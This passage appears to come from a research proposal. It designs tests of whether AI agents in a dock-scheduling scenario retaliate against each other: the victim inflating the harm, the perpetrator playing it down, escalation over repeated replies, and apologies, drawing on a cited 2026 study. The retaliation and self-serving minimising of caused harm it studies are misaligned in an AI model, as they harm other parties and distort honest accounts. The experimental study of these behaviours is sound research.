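With *v*/*p* = 1.2, the formula predicts that agent B will answer 1.2 × 20 = 24 minutes and that the third agent, which has no stake, will answer 20. Agent A counts the delay it caused at *p* and the delay it would suffer in return at *v*, so its predicted answer is 20/1.2 ≈ 16.7 minutes. The victim's answer would be 1.44 times the perpetrator's, or 1.2 squared, because both biases affect each side, raising the victim's answer and lowering the perpetrator's. If all three answer 20, as they may when the log includes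 an exact number, the researcher should repeat the test with a harm described only in words and a list of possible replies that people have already ranked by severity. The third agent's answer would then be the benchmark.

The researcher separately asks agent B what it will actually do, with "nothing" as one of the options. Dividing that reply by the one it called equal gives *g*. The reply should leave agent B slightly worse off, so that greed can't be mistaken for retaliation. The prompt should also not mention rivals or weakness. To test the effect of blame, half of the logs would explain that a road closure caused the late booking, and the researcher would compare how often each role wants a reply with and without the explanation.

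Agents could then continue for ten replies, with the same model on both sides in some exchanges and different models in others. If the single answers give *r* = 1.2 but the tenth reply is still about as large as the first harm, the judgments aren't determining the actions. The researcher should report the average and largest tenth reply, and how many exchanges got that far.

The exchange could also include apologies. *From Apology to Action* (2026) has pairs of identical models play a prisoner's dilemma in which both players' decisions about apologising become visible before the next move. The paper examines when models apologise, whether cooperation follows, and how the opponent responds. At the dock, an agent that plays down the delays it causes will probably apologise less often than the third agent thinks it should. That would reveal a low *p* even in an agent that never retaliates.
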